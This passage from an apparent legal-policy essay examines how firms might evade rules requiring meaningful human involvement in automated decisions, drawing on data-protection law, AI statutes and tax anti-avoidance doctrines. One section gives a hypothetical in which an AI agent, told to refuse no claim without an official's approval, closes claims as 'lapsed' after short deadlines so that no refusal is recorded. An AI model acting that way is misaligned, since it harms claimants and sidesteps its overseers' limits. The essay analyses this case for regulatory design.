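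Most of these criteria concern a reviewer's capacity. Lender B could train its officers, give them full authority, allow twenty minutes a file and still find that they accept whatever the model recommends. The Spanish authority addresses this problem by asking for diligence, and the Dutch one by asking assessors to overrule the algorithm when necessary. But neither specifies how a regulator would establish that a particular officer had done so. That requires evidence about how people use AI advice.

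### "No meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom has put the regulators' idea into legislation. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, produced the decision. The 2025 Act put the same wording into *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement. The amended version has been fully in force since February 5, 2026. A minister may make regulations that describe cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

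The Act tightened the definition, but it also now lets British firms make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data. A firm that claims a human decided is therefore trying to escape the safeguards, and a regulator can reject that claim without forbidding automated decisions.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives the details in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a reviewer needs the ability, discretion and authority to change the outcome, must understand the system's logic and limits, and must take the relevant data into account. The reviewer has to do this for every person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. The consultation closed on May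 29, with a final version to follow (ICO, 2026).

A harder part of the draft concerns rules that people set in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards it takes and software rejects the others, a human made the decision. But designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. A lender could try to use the first point to get around the second by saying that its board adopted the rule "refuse anyone who scores under 600" and the software merely applies it. This argument should fail under the draft because working out the score is itself an evaluation of the applicant, but it would probably succeed for the rule "refuse anyone under 18".

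The ICO also spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions. They pointed out that hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The evidence suggested otherwise, because managers facing many applications were unlikely to look at candidates with low scores.

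In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training tells her to review everyone, but she studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. A green candidate in the same process may get a genuine human decision. This resembles the finding about low credit scores in the SCHUFA case. An average across all candidates could therefore hide the lack of real review for the reds.

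These findings are the closest evidence so far of employers avoiding a test for human decisions, although "avoidance" may be unfair to many of them because they seem to have believed their own label. Thirty is also a small number, and the report does not show how common the practice is. Still, the findings are a reason to judge the process by what managers do with each group of candidates, since an honest employer can mislabel a tool as easily as a dishonest one.

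### Tests that ask what the output did

Whether Article 22 or its British successor applies depends on how much the person contributed, while other laws depend on how much the machine's output influenced the result. A token signature should be less useful for avoiding these other laws, because adding a person does not by itself remove the machine's influence.

The EU AI Act takes this approach in Article 6(3). The Act lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and attaches heavier duties to them. The EU has postponed the start of these duties. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system does one of four things: carries out a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects deviations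 from earlier decision patterns without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does a "preparatory task" for an assessment.

That last phrase looks like the label SCHUFA wanted. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a credit agency could not use the exemption for its scores. The exemption is more useful to a firm whose tool sorts or summarizes documents. The provider classifies the system itself. Under the Act's 2024 text, it must record its reasons before selling the system, register it, and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. Authorities can fine a provider who misclassified a system to circumvent the rules.

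California, by contrast, narrowed its rules on automated decision-making technology during drafting. An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by serving as a key factor in it. The final text covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

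Under the agency's definition of that involvement, the person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. So "substantially" now means nearly the same as "solely", though the human whose involvement takes a business outside the rules must meet a demanding definition. Lender B's officers would fail it if they never analyze anything. But an officer who reads the score and the file and then adopts the score every time has a good argument that she passes.

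Colorado's law has changed more than any of these. Its 2024 Act covered AI tools that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

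Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as lending, housing, employment and insurance. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

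Under this definition, both Lender A and Lender B probably fall within the law, and neither can avoid it by pointing to an officer. People who get an adverse outcome then have a right to human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Colorado thus separates the question of whether the law applies from the question of whether a human really decided.

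The wording still has weak points. Lender A could argue that the output affected no outcome because its officers would have refused the same applicants without the model. The reply would be that the statute lists scoring and recommending as ways to affect an outcome. The exemptions also leave a gap. One covers actions that use a tool to summarize information for human review, provided that the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. But a separate exemption, in the definition of the technology itself, covers a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, without that condition. A summary that omits the applicant's best evidence could determine the outcome even if the tool produces no score.

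Regulators may still close some of these gaps. The Colorado General Assembly authorized the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The attorney general's Department of Law published draft rules on August 11, 2026, and in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) it asks the public for views on material influence in particular. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the draft also stresses that human review must be independent and that the reviewer must have authority to override an adverse outcome. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) lists a public hearing for October 26.

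### New York City's missing notices

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a vague threshold that the regulated firm applies alone. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools. An employer that uses one to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies if the tool issues a score, classification or recommendation that the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

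The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then narrowed "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. These criteria are precise enough for employers to plan around. An employer that gives a model's score 40% of the weight and an interview, a test and references 20% each is covered, but it can avoid coverage by giving all four 25%, even though the score may still settle most of the close cases.

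The employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition. If it concludes that the tool doesn't, it need not publish or file anything, or tell anyone why.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the legal definition, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this state "null compliance" because nobody outside the firm can tell which of the three explanations is true.

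The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two about these tools in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because candidates who get no notice have little reason to suspect that a tool was used. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line about such tools never reached the department.

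Part of this was weak enforcement, which a better threshold would not have fixed. But the threshold made enforcement harder, because the law gave investigators no record to start from. Colorado risks repeating the mistake. Its record-keeping duty falls on a "deployer", which the Colorado General Assembly defines as a business that uses covered technology. A lender that decides its tool has no material influence is not a deployer, so this duty would not require it to record how it reached that conclusion. The AI Act handles this better, since a provider who claims the exemption must write down why. An AI delegation limit could place the same duty on the firm that uses the system, because that firm knows what its staff do with the output.

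The table sorts the six tests by what triggers them. The firm makes the first classification under every test, but the sanctions for getting it wrong differ.

| Test | Trigger | Who classifies | How an advisory label could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Sole automation, including a score on which a third party draws strongly | The firm, then a data protection authority or court | The firm lists the score as one factor among several and points to a few cases where staff departed from it |
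| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Sole automation, meaning no meaningful human involvement | The firm, then the regulator or a court | A trained reviewer with full authority opens every file and never uses the authority |
| California regulations | Substantial replacement, meaning use of the output without human involvement | The business, then the state's regulators | The reviewer analyzes the output and the file, then adopts the output every time |
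| New York City, Local Law 144 | Substantial assistance or replacement | The employer, with no duty to record why a tool falls outside | The employer gives the score the same weight as another criterion |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Material influence on the outcome, as part of a test of significant risk | The provider, who must document an exemption | The provider describes the tool as preparing an assessment, provided that it does not profile people |
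| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Material influence, meaning a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome | The business, then the attorney general | The tool produces a selective summary instead of a score, or the firm argues that staff would have decided the same way |

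## Joining divided steps into one decision

Most of these tests measure how much one tool influenced one decision, so a firm can try to escape them by using several tools that each have a little influence. Taxpayers try the same thing when they split a sale into transfers that each look harmless. Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts can treat those transfers as one sale. The Tax Adviser's *step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. Courts may disregard those stops.

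In *Attacking Tax Shelters*, Grossberg (2018) notes that courts sometimes use the doctrine to define "the transaction" before they ask whether it has economic substance. A regulator of AI decisions needs to work in the same order, because nobody can tell whether a human made a decision without first establishing where the decision starts and ends.

### An apartment building and its tenants

The clearest example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945). A married couple who were a company's two shareholders orally agreed, on its behalf, to sell its apartment building to the tenants. To avoid tax on the sale, the company then transferred the building to the couple, who sold it to the tenants in their own names. They took $1,000 off the price because the tenants had already paid that much to the company. The Court held that the company had made the sale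 and owed the tax.

Five years later, in *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950), the Court declined to combine the steps of a very similar sequence. The deeds in the two cases looked much the same, but this time the company had refused to sell its assets and the shareholders had negotiated the sale themselves.

### Three tests for joining steps

Lower courts have since developed three tests for deciding when steps belong together, and the government usually needs to satisfy only one.

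Under the binding commitment test, a court joins the steps only if somebody was already obliged to take the later ones when the taxpayer took the first. The test comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), in which the Supreme Court refused to join stock transfers spread over several years because no such obligation existed. It is the most predictable of the three tests, since a judge can usually look for the obligation in a contract, but it is also the easiest to avoid, because the parties can leave the promise out. Even the steps in *Court Holding* would probably not be joined under this test, since state law made the couple's oral agreement unenforceable. Later courts have rarely used it, and one remarked that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only steps that the parties had bound themselves to take.

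Under the mutual interdependence test, a court joins steps if the legal relations that one step created would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series". The Tenth Circuit applied this test in *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. United States* (1991). A grocery wholesaler owned, through a subsidiary, 99.97% of Weston, a holding company with several supermarkets. The manager of one supermarket wanted to buy it. On December 23, 1980, Weston merged into the manager's company in exchange for $300,000 in cash and a note for about $9 million. Immediately afterwards, the wholesaler's subsidiary bought back everything except the one supermarket. The wholesaler then claimed a loss of about $2.35 million, which it could not have deducted if it had liquidated Weston.

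The judges found the two steps interdependent for three reasons. The merger agreement would end automatically if the buyback agreement ended. The buyback agreement referred to the merger agreement instead of listing the assets, which were worth over nine million dollars. Both deals closed on the same day. The court ignored the steps the wholesaler had taken and then reversed, which left a manager buying one supermarket for $300,000 and a parent company liquidating its subsidiary.

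Under the end result test, a court joins steps that the parties intended from the outset as parts of one plan to reach a particular result. The best-known case is *King Enterprises, Inc. v. United States* (1969). Minute Maid, a juice company, bought the coffee producer Tenco in September 1959 for cash, notes and its own shares, and merged Tenco into itself the following spring. One of Tenco's former shareholders asked the court to join the purchase and the merger, which would defer its tax on the shares it had received. The court did so, although Minute Maid had not been obliged to merge and no testimony showed that the sellers knew it would.

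The taxpayer here must have intended to reach the result, but need not have wanted to save tax. In the Tenth Circuit's *True v. United States* (1999), a family had its oil company buy ranch land, then moved the land through another oil business and the family members to the family's ranching partnership. The family gave a business reason for the detour, saying it let the parents pay a larger share of the price. The court accepted that this was a reason but joined the steps anyway, because the family admitted that it had meant the land for the ranching partnership from the beginning. The court reasoned that almost any taxpayer can point to some business reason or economic effect.

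The same facts can therefore satisfy one test and not another. In *Associated Wholesale Grocers*, the judges ruled out the end result test because the liquidation statute set specific conditions instead of depending on the result. They then joined the steps under the interdependence test. In *King Enterprises*, the steps met the end result test without any binding commitment.

Judges can also disagree about how to apply the same test, as they did in *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982). The owners of a group of franchises wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in stock for accounting reasons. In the April 1973 merger, the owners took stock they could not yet sell freely, with a right to have it registered for sale, and that fall they sold nearly all of it. The Tax Court treated the merger and the sale as separate because the owners were not bound to sell. The appeals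 court called the interdependence test "more practical and less legalistic than that". It reasoned that the owners would never have merged without a way to sell, so the steps should be treated as one transaction.

### From *Ramsay* to ordinary interpretation

British judges began joining steps in *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v. Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). A farming company with a taxable gain bought a ready-made scheme meant to produce a tax-exempt gain on one asset and a matching deductible loss on another. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, looked at the scheme as a whole and found neither a gain nor a loss.

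In *Furniss v. Dawson* (1984), a family that wanted to sell its shares first exchanged them for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which then sold the original shares to the buyer and kept the money. The Lords taxed the family as if it had sold directly, even though the steps did not cancel each other out. Lord Brightman said a step could be ignored only if it belonged to a preordained series and had no business purpose apart from avoiding tax. Four years later, in *Craven v. White*, a narrow majority refused to join two steps because the final sale had still been uncertain when the taxpayers took the first one.

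In *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v. Mawson* (2004), the Lords refused to treat Lord Brightman's conditions as a free-standing rule against pointless steps, although they read like one. A leasing company had bought a gas pipeline from an Irish gas utility, leased it back and claimed a tax allowance for the purchase. The purchase money went round in a circle, so the utility never had free use of it. The Lords still allowed the claim, because the statute gave the allowance to a lessor that spent money on equipment for its leasing trade, regardless of what the seller did with the money.

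Since then, British courts have described *Ramsay* as ordinary purposive interpretation. A judge works out what kind of transaction the statute covers and then asks whether the facts, viewed realistically, are of that kind. The judges had a constitutional reason for this description, since only Parliament can impose a tax. In practice, it means that whether to join the steps now depends on the statute. Karen Brown, an American scholar whom Grossberg discusses, has argued that American courts should likewise focus on the statute's purpose.

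The British approach is the better starting point for AI. A signature at the end of a chain of models satisfies a delegation limit that requires only a signature, whether or not the steps are joined. But if the limit requires an official to assess the claim, a regulator has to check the whole chain for that assessment. The instruction to "view the facts realistically" gives a regulator little help with a particular chain, though, and the American tests are more useful there.

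### Ignoring a step and inventing one

The main limit on the doctrine is that courts may not invent steps, though they may join real ones or ignore some of them. In *Esmark, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1988), Mobil bought a large block of Esmark's shares from the public and exchanged them with Esmark for an oil subsidiary. The government wanted to treat this as if Esmark had sold the subsidiary to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares. The Tax Court refused because that would have meant inventing new steps.

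The line is less clear than it sounds, because a court that ignores a middle step has to say what is left, and that may be something nobody did. In *True*, the ranching partnership never bought land from a rancher, yet the Internal Revenue Service taxed the family as if it had. Perhaps the limit is better stated as a rule that a court may connect the real starting point to the real end point, but may not substitute different steps between them because those steps would cost the parties more.

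A taxpayer may also choose between two direct routes. Grossberg describes a ruling about a parent company that could have merged either of its two subsidiaries into the other. The direction could affect the tax, but the government accepted the parent's choice. By the same reasoning, a regulator reviewing the use of AI may ignore a clerk's click that decided nothing, but may not assume that an official would have granted the claim. It also may not treat an agency where officials decide first and a model checks afterwards as if the model had decided first and the officials had checked.

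### One benefits claim, five steps

Suppose a law says that only an official may refuse a claim for housing benefit, and that an AI system has made the decision if its output is the main reason for the refusal. A woman applies, and her claim goes through five steps:

1. A document check compares her payslips with her bank statements, fails to read one payslip, and marks the file "partly verified".
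2. A fraud model gives her a score of 62 out of 100. The agency investigates only people who score above 80, so nothing happens yet.
3. A ranking tool combines the mark with the score and places her in the lowest of three groups, which officials read when they have time. They seldom have time.
4. After 21 days, a drafting tool writes a letter refusing the claim because she hasn't proved her income.
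5. A clerk with 150 such letters on his screen sends it.

The agency can say that none of its four tools was the main reason for the refusal. One checked documents, one produced a score too low to matter, one sorted the work and one typed a letter. The agency can add that a member of staff sent the letter.

Under the binding commitment test, a regulator would ask whether anything made the later steps obligatory when the document check ran. No contract did, but if the agency's software starts each tool automatically when the previous one finishes, the chain from the check to the draft letter is more certain than most contracts, which a party can break. The regulator could join those four steps based on the software settings alone, but not the fifth, because the clerk is free not to send the letter. An agency could also avoid this test by having somebody press a button between steps two and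 three.

The interdependence test gives a different answer. Officials need complete files whatever happens next, so the document check could reasonably count as a separate step. But the agency would have little use for a score of 62 except to rank the claim, and no use for the draft letter unless somebody sent it. The regulator would therefore treat the score, the ranking, the letter and the clerk's click as one decision. The agency would object that ranking helps any busy office organize its work. That is true of claims that officials eventually read, but for the lowest group the ranking mostly determines who gets a letter without an official reading the claim. In *True*, the judges compared the steps with what they would expect in a genuine business setting. A regulator could similarly ask whether an office whose officials assessed each claim would draft a refusal before anyone had opened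 the file.

The end result test depends on what the agency planned. Suppose the agency wrote in a planning memo that claims in the lowest group should "resolve without officer time". The regulator could then join all five steps, including the document check, because the agency designed them to produce refusals. It wouldn't matter whether the agency was trying to get around the law. But if three departments bought the tools in different years and nobody ever looked at the chain as a whole, the regulator couldn't join the steps under this test, even though the woman would get the same letter. The agency could also argue about what the "result" was. If it was "processing claims", every step in every office serves it, which is why critics call this test open-ended.

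Joining the steps shows that the refusal began with the fraud score or earlier, and that the four tools together were the main reason for it unless the clerk did more than click. This doesn't settle the case against the agency, because the joined decision might still be a human one if the clerk had read the file and could have granted the claim.

The British Home Office made a similar defense of a real ranking tool. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes the software, which the Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers gave riskier applicants more scrutiny. When two organizations challenged the tool, the Home Office said that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool in August 2020 before a court could hear the case. Joining the steps would make the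 ranking part of the decision, but the decision would still have a human part, since officers examined the applications. Palmiotto finds that automation usually divides up a decision in this way without replacing the person, and that EU law mostly fails to capture this pattern.

### When the steps belong to different firms

Now suppose an identity company checks the documents, a credit agency supplies the fraud score, a software company ranks the claims, and the benefits agency drafts and sends the letter. The binding commitment test works better here than it did inside one agency, because separate firms need contracts. If the ranking company's contract names the credit agency's score as an input and ends when the supply of scores ends, the regulator has almost the same evidence the court had in *Associated Wholesale Grocers*.

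The interdependence test is harder to apply when a step comes from a supplier with other customers. A credit agency that sells the same score to fifty customers has a good reason to produce it whether or not the benefits agency ever refuses anyone. But the benefits agency bought the score for its own chain, where it is fruitless without the ranking. A regulator has to choose whose point of view counts. For deciding what happened to the claimant, the better choice is the point of view of the organization that put the chain together, which here is the benefits agency.

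Critics of *King Enterprises* argue that it is unfair for the end result test to change one party's tax because of another party's later act if the first party neither knew nor should have known that the act was coming. A defender of the case replies that once a court has joined the steps for the party that knew, every party should report them in the same way, because otherwise each side can choose the description that suits it. That happened in *King Enterprises* itself, where the buyer had treated the deal as a taxable purchase while the seller won tax-deferred treatment for its shares.

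An AI law can join the steps to decide whether refusing the claimant was an AI decision, and separately impose duties only on firms that knew, or should have known, how others would use their output. SCHUFA would have had trouble claiming that it didn't know what banks did with its scores, but a company that sells software for reading payslips could probably claim that it didn't know how its output was used.

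The judges in *True* also looked harder at the family's transfers because related parties can arrange their affairs without really bargaining. Grossberg proposes separate tests for unrelated and related parties. For unrelated parties, a court would look for a mutual intention in their contracts and conduct. For related parties, it would ask whether unrelated parties under similar business constraints would have built a similar series of steps. The second test would be useful for examining a lender that sets up a subsidiary just to run its credit model.

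### When an AI agent divides its own work

An AI agent is a system that works toward a goal by choosing its own steps. Suppose the agency replaces its four tools with an agent and tells it to clear the backlog but refuse no one without an official's approval. The agent starts asking claimants with weak files for one more payslip within five days. When they don't reply in time, it closes their claims as "lapsed". No official has approved a refusal, because none has been recorded. Nobody at the agency planned this or knew about it.

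The binding commitment test is nearly useless here because the agent may choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. Lord Brightman's requirement of a preordained series would fail for the same reason.

Under the end result test, it is unclear whose intention counts. The agency intended to clear the backlog, and a regulator could say that this is enough, but the agency had expressly ruled out unapproved refusals. Some AI agents write down a plan before they act. The plan would be worth reading, but it may not describe what drove the agent's choices, and courts would have to decide whether a machine's plan can count as an intention. A firm should not be able to win on the question of intention by leaving its agent unsupervised.

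The interdependence test applies even if nobody planned the steps. The regulator can check whether anyone used the extra payslips that arrived. If officials read them and paid some of the claimants, the requests had a purpose of their own. If nobody opened them, the requests served only to start a five-day clock, and the regulator should treat the requests and the closures as one decision.

A drafter could also address this in advance by treating everything an agent does on one person's case between two human decisions as a single act. The number of steps would then not affect the legal result, and no one would have to prove a plan. Harmless chains of clerical work would also count as single acts, but that matters little where an official then decides the case. Much would depend on what counts as a human decision, since a firm could otherwise divide the chain again by having someone click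 to approve each step.

### Where joining should stop

One objection to joining steps is that every large organization divides its work. A bank has one person check identity, another value the house and a third approve the mortgage, and nobody thinks this is a trick. If a regulator may join every step that contributed to a decision, it could reach back to the board that set the lending policy, or to the people who labeled the model's training data.

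A regulator can partly solve this problem by starting the chain at the first act that concerns the particular person and ending it at the act that takes effect on them. This leaves out the lending policy and the training data, though they may matter for other reasons. The regulator still needs a way to tell which of the remaining steps belong together. Four signs seem relevant, and the tax cases suggest that they deserve very different weights.

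A fixed order is weak evidence, because any sensible office checks documents before it decides.

A short interval is also weak evidence that steps belong together. Grossberg notes that courts have joined events five years apart and refused to join events thirty minutes apart. In *Heintz v. Commissioner* (1955), the Tax Court treated a sale of stock and a merger as separate although both took place within three days. Timing did count against the wholesaler in *Associated Wholesale Grocers*, but the contracts in that case required the steps to follow each other immediately. With software, speed is even weaker evidence, since honest and dishonest systems are equally fast.

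The best sign that divided steps form one decision is the absence of an exit between them. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a buyer held options on three parcels of land and could exercise any of them separately, depending on how much money Congress provided. The court found the purchases were not interdependent. In a ruling that Grossberg describes, a company distributed a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, and the subsidiary promptly merged with another company. The government treated the two steps as separate because the shareholders could have voted against the merger.

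But an exit has to be real. The McDonald's franchise owners were free to keep their stock, and the appeals court gave that freedom little weight because everyone knew they wanted cash. The Lords took a similar view in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v. Scottish Provident Institution*, a British case decided on the same day as *Barclays Mercantile*. The parties had built in a small chance that their scheme would not go through as planned, so that nobody could call it preordained, and the Lords ignored that chance. A regulator should therefore ask how many claims leave the chain between the ranking and the letter, and what happens to them. In the mortgage example, a low valuation sends some applications back for a smaller loan, and the person who approves mortgages sees the valuer's reasons. If a claim in the lowest group can leave only when a clerk notices something odd among 150 letters, the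 exit is probably there for show.

A single designer is helpful evidence but not essential. The Tenth Circuit noted that Liberty Global's diagram of Project Soy went through sixteen versions, and a paper trail like that makes the end result test easy to apply. But a well-run hospital also has one person design its admissions process, and no human designed the steps taken by the agent that closed claims as lapsed. If the law required a single designer, firms would have a reason to let their systems grow with nobody in charge of the whole.

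These signs support making interdependence the main test in an AI law and treating the lack of a real exit as the chief evidence of interdependence. An automatic link in the software could create a presumption that the steps belong together, which a firm could rebut by showing that people regularly took cases out of the chain. The end result test could remain for firms that had a written plan for the whole series. An honest firm would still have to keep records of how its tools feed into each other, which could be a burden for a small office that bought them from several suppliers.

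## Testing purpose: why was the human step there?

Once the steps of the housing benefit claim are joined, a clerk remains at the end of the chain, and the agency will say he is there to decide. Under a purpose test, the question is why the agency put him there. Tax judges have asked questions like this since *Gregory*, and people who set up a transaction only to save tax sometimes admit it in emails. But most taxpayers have more than one reason for what they do, and legislatures have disagreed about how much each should count.

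### How five tax laws word the question

Under section 7701(o) of the American tax code, a taxpayer needs a "substantial purpose" other than saving federal income tax, as well as a real change in economic position. A taxpayer who wants to save tax can still meet the purpose requirement by also having a substantial business reason. Jones notes in *Patel* that one appeals court had accepted such mixed motives even before Congress codified the doctrine. A firm with several reasons can therefore meet the purpose requirement fairly easily, since only one of them has to be good enough.

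Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) tests for a bad reason, the pursuit of a tax benefit. Until 2024 it covered only transactions whose primary purpose was the tax benefit, so a firm could win by showing that a business reason mattered more. Parliament widened the rule in the Government of Canada's *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023* (2024). A transaction that produces a tax benefit now counts as an avoidance transaction unless one can reasonably conclude that the benefit was "not one of the main purposes". The law firm TaxPage points out that the rule can now reach transactions with valid commercial reasons. Tax officials no longer have to rank a firm's motives, but they still have to show abuse.

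The European Union's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 also covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, but only if they are not "genuine", meaning that the firm did not adopt them for valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. An authority can prove the tax motive about as easily as in Canada, but the firm can then use its commercial reasons as a defense.

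Australia's general rule, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, applies only if the tax benefit was the "sole or dominant" purpose, which is a higher bar. Judges can infer that purpose without having to find out what anybody was thinking. They look at eight listed matters, including how the parties carried out the scheme, its form and substance, its timing, and whose finances it changed. The tax authority can therefore win without an incriminating email, and a director's sworn statement that he never thought about tax does little to help the firm.

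The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), in the Finance Act 2013, applies only if gaining a tax advantage was the main purpose, or "one of the main purposes", of an arrangement and the arrangement is abusive. An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions in question. Judges must decide whether anyone could reasonably hold that the arrangement was reasonable, even if they would not say so themselves. The taxpayer therefore wins if sensible people could disagree, which makes outrageous schemes easy to condemn but protects those that are merely doubtful.

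The wording would also matter for a human step. Suppose a lender's board paper gives two reasons for having an officer sign the model's refusals. The main reason is to satisfy a delegation limit on paper without letting anyone slow the model down. A smaller reason is to catch typing errors in applications, and the officers do catch some. In the table, satisfying the limit on paper counts as the equivalent of a tax benefit.

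| Wording | What it makes easier to prove | The lender's signature step |
|---|---|---|
| US: a substantial purpose apart from tax | That the firm had a good reason | Passes on purpose if catching typing errors is a substantial reason |
| Canada: the benefit is one of the main purposes | That a bad reason mattered, whatever else did | Fails on purpose, though the regulator must still show abuse |
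| EU: one of the main purposes, and not genuine | That a bad reason mattered, subject to a commercial defense | May escape, because the officers do catch errors |
| Australia: dominant purpose, inferred from listed matters | A bad motive that nobody admits | Fails if the listed matters bear out the board's ranking, but would pass if catching errors mattered more |
| UK: nobody could reasonably call it reasonable | That a scheme was outrageous | Fails only if no sensible credit manager could defend the step |

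The British wording would be hard to apply to AI at first, because it works best where a profession has fairly settled views about what is acceptable. People agree much less about how long an officer should spend reviewing a model's recommendation. For some years, a lender could probably find a sensible person to defend almost any review in which the officer opens the file.

### The same bottling agreements, read two ways

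Judges can still disagree about purpose when they have a list of objective matters to consider. In *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025), the High Court of Australia split four to three over one set of agreements.

Schweppes Australia, an independent company, bottled and sold PepsiCo's drinks. It bought the flavor concentrate from a PepsiCo subsidiary in Australia. Its agreements with PepsiCo's American companies also let it use their trademarks, but provided for no royalty. If Schweppes had paid them one, the American companies would have owed Australian withholding tax on it. The Commissioner of Taxation argued that the price of the concentrate included a hidden royalty. As an alternative, he relied on the diverted profits tax, a part of Part IVA aimed at multinationals. The test for this tax uses the same eight matters and a few more, but obtaining the tax benefit need only be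 one of the principal purposes.

The High Court of Australia ruled for PepsiCo on August 13, 2025. The majority held that Schweppes had paid only for concentrate, so PepsiCo had gained no tax benefit. That settled the case, but the majority also commented on PepsiCo's purpose. The three dissenters thought there was a tax benefit, so they had to decide the question of purpose.

The withholding tax in dispute came to about 1% of what Schweppes had paid. The majority called this negligible for such large companies and thought it counted strongly against a tax purpose. The dissenters agreed with the trial judge that the amount was large enough to support one.

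PepsiCo had been selling through independent bottlers in roughly this way since the early 1900s, and the majority saw this as an established and entirely commercial practice. The dissenters gave the history little weight because only PepsiCo could have produced detailed evidence of why it still used this pricing in 2009, and it had not. The trial judge had said it would be unsafe to assume that tax played no part. The majority agreed, adding that it would be "unthinkable" for sophisticated businesses to ignore tax when they negotiate, but they did not think that taking tax into account was enough.

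The judges also disagreed about whether the form of the deal matched its substance, and this seems to have caused much of their other disagreement. The majority thought the contracts accurately recorded a sale of concentrate, while the dissenters thought Schweppes was in substance paying for the trademarks too. Corrs' *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo, Inc* (2025), a law firm's guide to the ruling, quotes the dissenters' remark that the commercial and economic substance "drives the outcome" on the question of purpose. Two judges in the court below had ruled for PepsiCo but said they would have found a tax purpose if the price had included a royalty.

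A regulator who applied such a list to the clerk's click would probably have the same trouble. Whether a judge sees an ordinary office procedure or a disguise will depend on whether she thinks the clerk decided the claim. The PepsiCo ruling may not make later tax cases much more predictable either. Bloomberg Tax's *Expect Australia Tax Scrutiny Despite PepsiCo Ruling, Pros Say* (2026) reports that the Australian tax office considers the ruling's effects largely limited to the facts of the case.

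### What Dr. Patel wrote down

Purpose is easier to prove when people put it in writing, as they did in *Patel*. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies and had his medical businesses buy policies from them and deduct the premiums. A small insurer could choose to pay tax only on its investment income if its premiums stayed within a limit, initially $1.2 million a year. The premiums could therefore escape income tax for both the businesses and the insurers.

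Dr. Patel had decided to form an insurer before he first spoke to a financial planner. The planner then described him in an email as the "MD paying almost 2.5M in income taxes". A tax attorney wrote a business plan for the first insurer, Magellan. The stated business reason was to keep profits that would otherwise go to commercial insurers, but the plan also limited Magellan's premiums to $1.2 million. Jones found that the plan served to justify a decision Dr. Patel had already made. Nobody had studied whether his businesses needed their own insurer or asked what the same policies would cost elsewhere.

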